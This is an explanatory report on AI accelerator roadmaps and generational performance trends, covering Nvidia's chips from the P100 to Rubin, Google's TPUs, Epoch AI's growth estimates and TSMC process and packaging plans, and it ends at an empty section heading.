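# AI accelerator roadmaps and how far future chip generations can be predicted

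## What is a generation of AI accelerators, and what does a roadmap promise?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. Companies use accelerators both to train models and to run them. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known ones, called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from graphics chips. Google designs TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own accelerators. Most of these companies don't manufacture their chips. TSMC, a contractor in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading-edge ones. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, about half of them Nvidia's.

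A generation is a new accelerator design from one maker, usually with a new architecture. Nvidia's latest three are Hopper (the H100 chip, shipping since late 2022), Blackwell (the B200, since late 2024) and Rubin, which reached customers in large numbers in the quarter ending October 2026. Between generations, a maker may sell a mid-cycle refresh. The H200 of 2024 was mainly an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, and the B300, or Blackwell Ultra, refreshed the B200 in the same way.

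Makers announce generations years before they ship them. A roadmap is a maker's public statement of which products it will release, when, and with what specifications. Nvidia's already extends past Rubin to a refresh called Rubin Ultra and a further generation called Feynman. Reading a roadmap takes some vocabulary, because the same chip can be listed at several speeds and the same phrase about timing can refer to several events.

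### How makers count speed

Most of the computation in an AI model is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies its input by a large grid of learned numbers, called weights. When a chip multiplies two n-by-n grids in the ordinary way, each of the n² entries in the result is a sum of n products, and no entry depends on any other. Thousands of small circuits can therefore compute entries at the same time, and an accelerator devotes much of its area to these circuits.

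A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts a paired multiplication and addition as two FLOP, as chipmakers usually do when reporting performance. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices then takes about 2n³ FLOP. For n = 10,000 that is 2 trillion, which a chip running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s finishes in two thousandths of a second.

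The number of operations an accelerator can perform per second depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 eight and FP4 four; INT8 is an eight-bit format for whole numbers. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the circuits that process them are smaller, so a designer can fit more circuits on the same silicon. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations per second.

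Nvidia's A100, the flagship before the H100, shows how much this matters. Epoch AI lists these peak speeds for the one chip:

| Format | Bits per number | Trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| FP64, general-purpose circuits | 64 | 9.7 |
| FP32, general-purpose circuits | 32 | 19 |
| FP16, general-purpose circuits | 16 | 78 |
| TF32, tensor cores | 19 | 160 |
| FP16, tensor cores | 16 | 310 |
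| INT8, tensor cores | 8 | 620 |

Tensor cores are circuits that only do small matrix multiplications. The speed rises about 64-fold from the first row to the last, even though the chip is the same. Similarly, when a maker quotes an old generation's speed in FP8 and a new one's in FP4, the change in number format doubles the quoted speed without any improvement in the design.

Some chips can also double their peak performance by skipping part of the work when the weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern. The peak "with sparsity" assumes this pattern, while the dense peak does not. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre estimates, Nvidia normally reports the sparse figure, which is double what applies to most uses. For the H100 in FP8, the sparse peak is 3,958 trillion operations per second and the dense peak is 1,979 trillion. Peak performance is comparable between chips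 only when the format is the same and both figures are dense. Even a dense peak is an upper limit, and utilisation is the share of it that a real workload achieves.

### Memory and links

An accelerator can only compute on data that has reached its processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the most expensive component of the package, consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. The A100 in the table reads 1.6 trillion bytes per second from its HBM. To keep its circuits busy at its INT8 peak, it has to perform nearly 400 operations for every byte it reads.

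Large models need many accelerators, which are connected by two kinds of network. A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators joined by the fastest links, so that they can work almost as one chip. Epoch AI notes that in Nvidia's NVL72 configuration, this group is 72 chips in a rack. The slower scale-out network joins these domains into a cluster. The industry customarily mixes bytes and bits when giving network speeds, which makes them easy to misread. According to Epoch AI's hardware data, the A100's bandwidth is 600 gigabytes per second within a server and 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) per second between servers.

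### H100-equivalents

To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak performance. Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit figures:

H100e = number of chips × (peak dense 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI chose eight bits because it believes the major labs now widely use eight-bit formats to train and run models.

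The same group also uses total processing performance, a measure that adjusts for bit width. It is the highest product of peak speed and number of bits across the formats a chip supports. The A100 peaks at 620 trillion operations per second in 8-bit format and 310 trillion in 16-bit format, so both products are about 5 × 10¹⁵. Most chips also have similar products across formats, so the choice between the two measures usually makes little difference.

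Multiplying speed by bit length does change the result for chips that run no faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI lists a supercomputer with 37,632 of AMD's MI250X chips, whose top speed is 1.44 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, both at 16 bits alone and at the best of 32, 16 and 8 bits. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed gives about 7,300 H100e. Multiplying each speed by its bit length before dividing gives about 14,600. Epoch AI states in the dataset's documentation that H100-equivalents are not a well-defined measurement.

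Sometimes the specification itself is in doubt. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data rates the Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e, based on a reported 512 trillion INT8 operations per second. Other reports give 345 trillion at FP16, which would be 0.35 H100e after normalising for bit width.

H100e's larger limitation is that it omits memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI reported on its *AI chips* page in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also includes memory and communication between chips. H100e is still the most practical unit for totals, but it seems a poor guide to how much better a new generation is at running models.

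### From design to data centre

Design comes first and takes years, mostly out of public view. Engineers settle the architecture, simulate it and lay out billions of transistors. This stage ends with tape-out, when the designer sends the final design to the factory. In August 2025 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the Rubin chips were "in fab". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* explained that the chips had therefore passed tape-out, and that Nvidia was waiting for them to come back so that it could check their performance, power and cost against its targets. A serious fault found during these checks can force a revision and another pass through the factory.

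Samples went to customers in February 2026, about half a year later. According to Williams, in *Nvidia Vera Rubin GPU samples ship to customers ahead of 2026 ramp*, sampling usually signals that the maker has frozen the main performance and power targets. Customers can then begin to qualify the hardware by testing it with their own systems and software.

In volume production, TSMC makes the processors on wafers, discs of silicon that each yield dozens of processors, and this step alone takes months. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes about ten weeks, within a range of 8 to 14, from a finished wafer to the sale of the accelerator. Testing and cutting the wafer take one to four of those weeks, and advanced packaging, final assembly and more testing take about eight. Advanced packaging mounts the processor dies (the cut pieces of silicon) and the HBM stacks close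 together in one unit. TSMC's process for this is called CoWoS.

The next stage is volume shipment, the delivery of chips to customers in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reported that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026. That was roughly a year after the chips were "in fab". Buyers still have to install the machines. Epoch AI assumes that a chip is running in a data centre one quarter after it is sold. Nvidia says the largest cloud companies needed only about a month for Rubin, half the time Blackwell took.

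Nvidia's announcements that year described production more loosely than these stages do. In January 2026 it declared Rubin in "full production", although its partners' products were not due until the second half of the year, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s ‘Revolutionary’ Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*. On 16 March, NVIDIA (2026) announced that seven of the platform's chips were "now in full production". On 31 May, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the platform was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would start in the fall. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

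These statements are compatible if "production" referred to the chips in January and to complete servers in May. Wccftech relayed a report consistent with this reading, in which TSMC would mass-produce the chips from early 2026 and server makers would ship in volume from the third quarter. So "in production" means that a factory is making the part, but customers may not have it for more than half a year.

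"Available" is vaguer still, since it can mean that server makers will take orders or that a cloud company has a first machine for rent. Epoch AI counts a chip as released on the first day someone could rent it, buy it (excluding pre-orders) or use it for machine learning, which may be well before most buyers get theirs. Blackwell, for example, first shipped in late 2024 and made up about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025, then nearly 70% of its data-centre computing revenue in the next quarter. Volume shipment is the fairest milestone to hold a maker to. A generation's slip is the time between the date first announced for volume shipment and the date achieved.

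### Four kinds of promise

A roadmap bundles together four promises, and a maker can keep one while missing another.

The date is usually a window, such as "the second half of 2026", for one of the milestones above. The chip can slip by months within that window without anyone outside the company knowing.

The specification covers peak performance in a stated format, memory capacity, bandwidth and power. Anyone can check these once the chip exists. Makers often add another kind of figure, such as the "10x agent throughput at scale" over Blackwell in Nvidia's release of 31 May. Nvidia chose the workload for that figure, and the result depends on the software and the whole rack as well as the chip. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* noted that the performance figures in a later Nvidia briefing came from the company and its customers and had not been independently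 tested.

The system configuration is the number of accelerators that work together and the rack that holds them. Names can be misleading here. Nvidia called its Rubin rack the NVL144 in August 2025 but was selling it as the NVL72 by 2026. The rack holds 72 packages with two processor dies in each, and Nvidia had first counted the dies and later the packages. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, once put Blackwell shipments at 6 million GPUs by counting dies, which is 3 million packages. The term "superchip" is also confusing, since a GB200 superchip consists of two B200 packages and a conventional processor.

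The quantity used to be a number of chips. Intel, for example, aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025. Large deals are now measured in gigawatts of electric power. NVIDIA (2025) announced a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of its systems for OpenAI, and an initial 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, so a gigawatt is enough for about 500,000 chips of 1,000 watts, or 250,000 chips of 2,000 watts. How much computing a gigawatt provides depends on which generation is delivered, and hence on the other three promises.

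### Who publishes roadmaps, and why

Nvidia and AMD publish roadmaps because they sell to outside customers, who must arrange land, power and cooling before the chips exist. Google long built TPUs for its own data centres, but it now faces the same pressure from outside customers. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity for Anthropic from 2027. It also describes an agreement for Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips, to work on future TPU generations. Broadcom's finance chief has spoken of more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

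Suppliers need the forecast as much as customers do, since memory makers and TSMC have to build capacity ahead of orders. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity stood at $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory, and it expects $203 billion of the total to fall in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028. Commitments on this scale are better evidence of what a company expects to build than a conference slide is, though they provide little information about the chip's specification.

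Investors are the third audience. On the November 2026 earnings call, Kress, by then interim chief executive, cited a "market-leading multi-year roadmap" and supply agreements running to the end of the decade among the reasons for confidence in the company, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. Wanting investors' confidence gives a maker some reason to announce early and describe progress generously. Nvidia is much more cautious in the legal text under its May release, where it offers products still in development on a "when-and-if-available basis" and disclaims any commitment on timing.

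## How much has performance improved from one generation to the next?

In 2016 Nvidia's best data-centre chip, the P100, could do about 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Ten years later Rubin can do 4,000 trillion, roughly 190 times as many. The table covers Nvidia's flagship chips over that decade, and all its peak figures are for dense operations.

| Chip | Shipping since | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Peak in shortest format (trillion per second) | Power (watts) | Price per chip |
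|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | mid-2016 | 21 | 21 (FP16) | 300 | $5,700 |
| V100 | autumn 2017 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 300 | about $10,000 |
| A100 | June 2020 | 312 | 624 (INT8) | 400 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 | October 2022 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 700 | $27,000–35,000 |
| B200 | late 2024 | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 1,200 | $33,000–42,000 |
| B300 (refresh) | mid-2025 | 2,500 | 15,000 (FP4) | 1,400 | $38,000–49,000 |
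| Rubin | August 2026 | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 1,800–2,300 | about $55,000 |

The peak performance figures and power ratings up to the H100 come from Nvidia's datasheets and are for the versions used in its eight-chip servers. The Blackwell rows are for GB200 and GB300 systems, where the chips run about 10% faster than the same chips sold alone. Rubin's peak performance figures come from Nvidia's published specifications for the NVL72 rack. The table leaves out the A100's four-bit integer mode, which Nvidia dropped in the H100.

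Prices are less certain than the other columns because Nvidia publishes no list price for its recent chips. Epoch AI estimated the ranges from the A100 to the B300 using press reports, analysts' figures and Nvidia's revenue disclosures. For Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per chip for the largest cloud companies. The dates are for first shipments, and large volumes generally followed within a quarter or two. Nvidia began shipping complete Rubin racks to paying customers in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

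Dividing each row by the one before gives the gain per generation. The B300 doesn't have its own row below because it is a refresh of an existing generation.

| Step | Years | 16-bit peak | Per year | Shortest format | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 1.25 | ×5.9 | ×4.1 | ×5.9 (16 bits to 16) | ×4.1 |
| V100 to A100 | 2.75 | ×2.5 | ×1.4 | ×5.0 (16 bits to 8) | ×1.8 |
| A100 to H100 | 2.3 | ×3.2 | ×1.6 | ×3.2 (8 bits to 8) | ×1.6 |
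| H100 to B200 | 2.1 | ×2.5 | ×1.6 | ×5.1 (8 bits to 4) | ×2.2 |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.7 | ×1.6 | ×1.3 | ×3.5 (4 bits to 4) | ×2.1 |
| P100 to Rubin | 10.1 | ×190 | ×1.7 | ×1,650 | ×2.1 |

The largest gain in 16-bit performance by far came between the P100 and the V100, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores. From the V100 onward, performance grew 32-fold in just under nine years, or about 48% a year, compared with 68% a year over the whole decade.

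The newest generation brings the smallest speedup of all at 16 bits. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that Nvidia widened Rubin's tensor cores only for FP8 and FP4 because it expects most AI work to move to those formats. As a result, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 at eight and four bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16.

The improvement since the H100 depends heavily on which figures are compared. Rubin's peak is 4 times the H100's at 16 bits and 8.8 times at eight bits. Comparing each chip in its shortest format gives 18 times. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for running models, which raises the multiple to 25. Its footnotes mark that figure as sparse and the 35,000 in the table as dense. According to Chu and colleagues, Rubin approaches the sparse figure only when the data contain enough zeros for it to skip, and many engineers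 doubt that this will work well. Chu and colleagues also say that Nvidia's claimed fivefold gain over the GB200 comes from comparing Rubin's sparse figure with the older chip's dense one.

### Power and price have risen too

A Rubin chip draws at least six times as much power as a P100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* put Rubin's power draw at about 1,800 watts, 400 more than the B300's. Chu and colleagues describe two default settings, 1,800 watts for efficiency and 2,300 watts for the greatest speed. They report that the higher setting increases the rack's power draw by 20% but improves performance by much less. Nvidia claims the same peak performance at both settings.

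Performance per watt has grown less over the decade than total performance. The P100 performed 0.07 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, the V100 0.42, the A100 0.78, the H100 1.4 and the GB200 2.1. Rubin reaches 2.2 at its efficient setting, hardly more than the GB200, and 1.7 at its faster one. Its gains are larger in shorter number formats. At the efficient setting, it performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as the GB200.

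Price has followed much the same pattern as power. The H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, but Epoch AI says it delivers 17 times as much computation per dollar. That figure seems to include a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, because the gain per dollar is about eightfold when both chips are measured at 16 bits and about sixteenfold when the H100's 8-bit peak is compared with the P100's 16-bit peak.

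### Google's TPUs

Google has developed two lines of TPUs in parallel, large chips for training and small, cheap ones mostly for running models. In the large line, peak 16-bit performance rose from 275 trillion operations per second with the v4, which Google offered in preview in May 2022, to 459 trillion with the v5p in December 2023 and 2,307 trillion with the v7 in November 2025. That is an 8.4-fold increase in three and a half years, or about 84% a year. In the small line, it rose from 197 trillion with the v5e in August 2023 to 918 trillion with the v6e fourteen months later.

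Some of Google's improvement was catching up with Nvidia. The TPU v4 was slower at 16 bits than Nvidia's A100, which had already been shipping for two years. The TPU v7 came about a year after Nvidia's GB200 and was within 8% of its performance. Nvidia's Rubin has since widened the gap again.

Epoch AI's median estimates are that Google pays $4,100 for a TPU v6e and $12,000 for a v7. At those prices, the newer v7 offers about 14% less computing speed per dollar than the v6e, though it has far more memory.

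### Epoch AI's fitted trends

Comparing flagships two at a time uses very little data. The usual alternative is to fit a growth rate to many chips, and most of the rates people cite come from Epoch AI. Its database covers more than 180 accelerators. Epoch AI includes a chip if someone has used it to train a notable model, if large cloud companies rent it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for machine learning. The specifications come from datasheets, and the launch prices come from news coverage and price archives.

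Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance grew 36% a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. This is about half the 68% a year in the table of flagships. Rahman describes tensor cores and shorter number formats as further improvements on top of the trend, so the 36% appears to leave out much of the V100's improvement. Epoch AI made the same distinction when it launched the database, and estimated that raw operations per second grew only about 20% a year before those innovations. Its overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, says "raw machine learning performance per chip" has grown 1.6-fold a year since 2015. This is close to the 68% for flagships and is probably the better guide to what buyers of top-end chips have seen.

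The trend in energy efficiency is less settled. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) reported a doubling every two years among leading GPUs and TPUs, which matches 40% a year. The November 2026 overview repeats the 40% but gives an inconsistent doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies only 29% a year. Epoch AI's older study, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found a doubling every 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs.

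Nvidia's flagship chips fit either rate, depending on the starting point. Their 16-bit operations per watt grew by 40% a year from the P100 to Rubin's efficient setting, but about half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from the step from the P100 to the V100. From the V100 onwards, the rate is 21%. At 8 bits, efficiency improved by about 34% a year from the A100 to Rubin. So 40% a year at a constant number format looks too high for recent generations.

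Price-performance has the longest record. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, many of them for gaming, found that peak 32-bit operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) reports that rate for AI chips specifically. Epoch AI prices the leading data-centre chips at one-eighth of the launch cost of a complete eight-chip Nvidia server, which includes the surrounding hardware, and adjusts for inflation with a producer price index. The November 2026 overview still reports performance per dollar doubling roughly every 2.5 years across generations, or about 32% growth a year.

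### What buyers actually got per dollar

All of these trends treat a chip that sold a few thousand units like one that sold millions. In August 2026 Epoch AI published a study that weights each chip by what customers spent on it. The study covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon over the twelve quarters from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter it computes:

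performance per dollar = sum over all chips of (total processing performance × units sold) ÷ sum over all chips of (price × units sold)

The measure is all the computing performance sold in the quarter, adjusted for bit width, divided by all the money spent on it, in constant 2025 dollars. Each chip therefore affects the result in proportion to its share of spending. In the last quarter of 2025, for example, $32 billion of the $60 billion total went to the GB300, which scored 2.33 on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1. Another $15.5 billion went to the GB200, which scored 1.76. The average for everything sold was about 2.3, almost the same as the GB300's score.

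A line fitted to the logarithms of the twelve averages implies growth of 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, which it obtained by refitting the line to random resamples of the data. By 5 November 2026, Epoch AI's summary page, *Trends in AI*, was using the 49% figure for chip performance per dollar.

Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell took over. Growth was slow at first because the H100 cost well over twice as much as the A100, which offset most of its more than threefold gain in peak performance. In 2023 it offered only about 27% more performance per dollar, and most buyers had already switched to it by then.

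Falling prices and changes in which chips were bought contributed to the later surge, alongside new designs. Epoch AI puts the H100's price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, the same chip offered 25% more performance per dollar. The H20, a weakened version of the H100 for the Chinese market, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar and accounted for a tenth of spending in the third quarter of 2024. By the end of 2025, after the US government restricted its export, it accounted for none, which raised the average performance per dollar.

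The growth estimate also depends on number format. The GB300's total processing performance is based on its FP4 speed, which is 50% higher than the GB200's. At eight or 16 bits, the GB300 is no faster, and it costs more. Using the GB300's eight-bit performance lowers the average for the final quarter of 2025 by about 18%. Refitting the line to the published quarterly figures with that change gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%. The higher rate applies to buyers who can use FP4 for much of their work.

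### Why the rates disagree

| Measure | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak per chip | AI accelerators in Epoch AI's database | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Machine-learning performance per chip | AI accelerators since 2015 | about 60% | 1.5 years |
| Operations per watt | leading GPUs and TPUs | 40% (disputed) | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit peak per dollar | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
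| Peak per dollar at launch price | leading data-centre chips | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Peak × bits per dollar spent | 24 chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different chips. In the study of 470 GPUs, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years among the 26 models that researchers used for notable AI systems, but only every 2.95 years among the best-value GPUs on sale each month. Epoch AI suspected that AI laboratories had moved up to better chips over time, which would make their purchases improve faster than the hardware on offer. The spending-weighted average also reflects what people bought, so it can rise when buyers switch to better chips, which they may do late and all at once.

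Falling precision accounts for more, because a trend at a fixed 16 bits excludes the gains from moving to eight or four, while a trend based on each chip's best format includes them. Multiplying speed by the number of bits is a compromise. It cancels the usual doubling of speed from halving the bits but still counts any gain beyond that, as with the GB300. All of these choices are reasonable, but only the fixed-format trends can continue indefinitely in the same form, because the formats in use have already shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four and can't shrink much further.

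The definition of price also affects these figures, especially in comparisons between makers. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so for them it uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, the TPU v6e appears to offer 3.3 times as much performance per dollar as the GB200. Epoch AI also estimates production costs of about $6,400 for a B200 and $1,600 to $1,900 for a v6e. Using production costs for both makers reduces the TPU's advantage to roughly 1.5 times, so most of the apparent advantage comes from Nvidia's profit margin. Average performance per dollar would also rise if spending shifted from Nvidia to TPUs, even in a year with no new chips.

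### Why short windows mislead

The peak 16-bit performance of Nvidia's flagship didn't change between late 2024 and August 2026, then rose by 60% in one step. The growth rate within that interval is zero, but it is very high if measured from just before the B200 to just after Rubin, because that period includes two launches in less than two years.

Because a new generation takes several quarters to displace the old one, weighting by spending smooths the steps, but it doesn't remove them. Fitting the same kind of line to only the first seven quarters of Epoch AI's series gives growth of about 10% a year, while fitting it to only the last six gives nearly 100%. From the third to the fourth quarter of 2025, when Blackwell was already dominant, the average rose by 2 to 3%.

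The true uncertainty about the long-run rate is probably wider than the interval of 36% to 66%. The twelve quarters contain only one complete changeover, from Hopper to Blackwell, so they amount to far fewer than twelve independent observations of how fast chips improve.

Rubin, which brought in nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, has 2.3 times the total processing performance of the GB300. At Morgan Stanley's figure of $55,000 per chip, it offers about 1.8 times as much performance per dollar. The gain is smaller at whole-rack prices. Morgan Stanley puts a Rubin rack at $7.8 million and a GB300 rack at about $4 million, which would reduce the gain to only 1.2 times. Chu and colleagues estimate that the capital cost per chip rises by about 45%, which would make the gain 1.6 times. The spending-weighted average should therefore rise again as Rubin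 replaces Blackwell, but the size of the increase depends as much on Nvidia's pricing as on the chip.

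## Where do the gains in computing speed come from, and which can be repeated?

Designers can raise a chip's peak performance by packing transistors more densely, putting more silicon in each package, adding circuits that only multiply matrices, using shorter number formats and supplying more power. Nvidia's chief scientist estimated the contribution of most of these in a talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024). Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's best single chip for running models rose about 5,000-fold. Dally attributes a factor of 32 to shorter number formats, 12.5 to more complex instructions (mainly for matrices), 2 to sparsity and 2 to larger dies. He attributes only a factor of 3 to better manufacturing processes, although smaller transistors are the best-known source of progress in computing.

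The split between number format and architecture depends partly on how the gains are counted, because any gain not credited to the number format is credited to architecture. The Next Platform reported an earlier version of Dally's breakdown, ending with the H100, that credited lower precision with a factor of 4 in the 1,000-fold gain. Dally's later slides seem to credit it with a factor of 16 over the same period. Either figure is defensible, because going from 32 bits to 8 makes each number a quarter as long and a simple multiplier circuit about a sixteenth as large.

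### One generation taken apart

The same exercise works for a single step between generations:

gain in peak performance = silicon area × transistors per mm² × number format × everything else

For the H100, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 mm². The B200 and Rubin each have two dies of nearly the largest size that anyone can manufacture, which HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts at around 800 mm² for Rubin. Rubin has 336 billion transistors. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*, that is about 62% more than Blackwell, which therefore has about 208 billion. With 800 mm² per die for both chips, the factors are:

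| Factor | H100 to B200 | B200 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | ×2.0 | ×1.0 |
| Transistors per mm² | ×1.3 | ×1.6 |
| Number format | ×2.0 (FP8 to FP4) | ×1.0 (FP4 to FP4) |
| Everything else | ×1.0 | ×2.2 |
| Peak performance, dense | ×5.1 | ×3.5 |

The B200's entire gain in computing speed over the H100 comes from more silicon and number formats with fewer bits. At the same number format, the B200 does no more arithmetic per transistor than the H100.

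Rubin keeps Blackwell's area and number format, and its denser transistors account for less than half of its gain in speed (on a logarithmic scale). Nvidia attributes much of the rest to tensor cores that process twice as much data per clock cycle. They take in longer rows and columns in each step, so a multiplication that needs four steps on Blackwell needs two on Rubin. Nvidia did not widen the tensor cores for 16-bit operations, and at that precision the H100, B200 and Rubin all deliver about 12 trillion operations per second for every billion transistors.

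Public data don't allow a finer breakdown. Nvidia doesn't publish exact die areas, and if Blackwell's dies measure 850 mm² instead of 800, some of the gain attributed to density comes from area. Density also depends on both the manufacturing process and the design, because memory cells pack more tightly than other circuits. Nvidia doesn't disclose what share of the transistors is in tensor cores either, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the tensor cores' gain comes from better design and how much from using more of the chip.

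Rubin's "everything else" factor also depends on the baseline. The B300 refresh raised Blackwell's FP4 peak by 50% with the same number of transistors, so measuring from the B300 reduces the factor from 2.2 to 1.4.

### Denser transistors

A new process node shrinks the transistors and the wires between them. More of them fit on each square millimetre, and each needs less electric charge to switch, which saves energy. TSMC states the benefit of a node as a gain in speed at the same power or a saving in power at the same speed. A designer can take one or the other, or some of each, but not both in full. These are the company's figures for its next nodes, as given by Focus Taiwan for N2, by TSMC for A16 and by a TSMC statement for A14:

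| Node | Compared with | Speed at same power | Power at same speed | Chip density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | N3E | +10–15% | −25–30% | more than +15% |
| A16 | N2P | +8–10% | −15–20% | up to +10% |
| A14 | N2 | +10–15% | −25–30% | about +20% |

TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in 2025. N2P, an improved version, uses 36% less power than N3E at the same speed. TSMC now expects volume production of A16 in 2027 and targets 2028 for A14, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

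These steps are small by historical standards. TSMC's N7 node had three times the logic density of N16 and used 55% less power. Moving from N3E to A16 fits only 23 to 27% more transistors in the same area, because the two density gains multiply to about 1.25. TSMC makes Rubin on N3P, a slightly better process than N3E, so Rubin's successor would gain a little less. The 62% jump in transistors from Blackwell to Rubin will be hard to repeat without more silicon.

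The energy saving is more valuable. By the same arithmetic, going from N3E to A16 cuts power at constant speed to just over half, which nearly doubles the operations per watt. Part of the saving comes from moving the wires that supply power to the back of the chip. They normally run through the front, where they take up space needed for signal wires and some voltage is lost along the way. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* notes that the change creates new problems and requires extra design work.

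TSMC's density figures also assume a typical chip made up of 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits, according to Tom's Hardware. Chips with a different mix will see larger or smaller density gains.

TSMC (2026) plans two derivatives of A14 for 2029. A13 is a shrink that saves 6% of area. A12 adds power delivery from the back of the chip and is meant for AI chips, but TSMC has not published figures for it. If A12 improves on A16 as much as A14 improves on N2, which Tom's Hardware expects, a chip made on it in 2029 would have about 1.5 times the transistor density of N3E and use about 40% of the power. This kind of gain can therefore be repeated, but each repetition takes two or three years and adds perhaps a fifth more transistors.

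### More silicon in each package

A lithography machine prints circuits by projecting light through a mask, called a reticle. The machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 mm²) at once. This reticle limit caps the size of a single die, and Nvidia's dies have been close to it for years. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has worked around the limit by joining two dies with a very fast link, so that software can treat them as one chip.

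Packages can still grow much larger. TSMC already produces CoWoS packages with 5.5 times the area of one reticle, including the space for memory. It plans to produce 14-reticle packages in 2028, which could hold 20 stacks of HBM and about ten large compute dies, five times as many as Rubin has. It expects a 40-reticle system that takes up much of a wafer in 2029.

Mechanical stress makes large packages hard to build. When heated by soldering or by the chip's operation, silicon expands much less than the plastic-based board underneath it. This bends the package, and the larger it is, the further its edges lift. Thousands of tiny connections can then crack or fail to form. HWCooling relayed reports that Nvidia had cancelled a planned four-die package because of technical problems. TSMC would also need enough packaging capacity to make such large packages in quantity.

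Adding a second die raises a chip's cost and power use by about as much as its speed, so computing gets cheaper only through savings on the links and equipment that the dies share. A buyer with a fixed budget or a fixed supply of electricity gains little from a package that is ten times as fast but costs ten times as much and uses ten times the power. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the speed gain from the H100 to the B200 came from adding a second die.

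TSMC can also stack dies. It plans to offer stacks of two A14 dies in 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections between them per unit of area as in its N2 stacks. Stacking shortens the distance data must travel, but the lower die's heat has to escape through or around the upper one.

### Circuits that only multiply matrices

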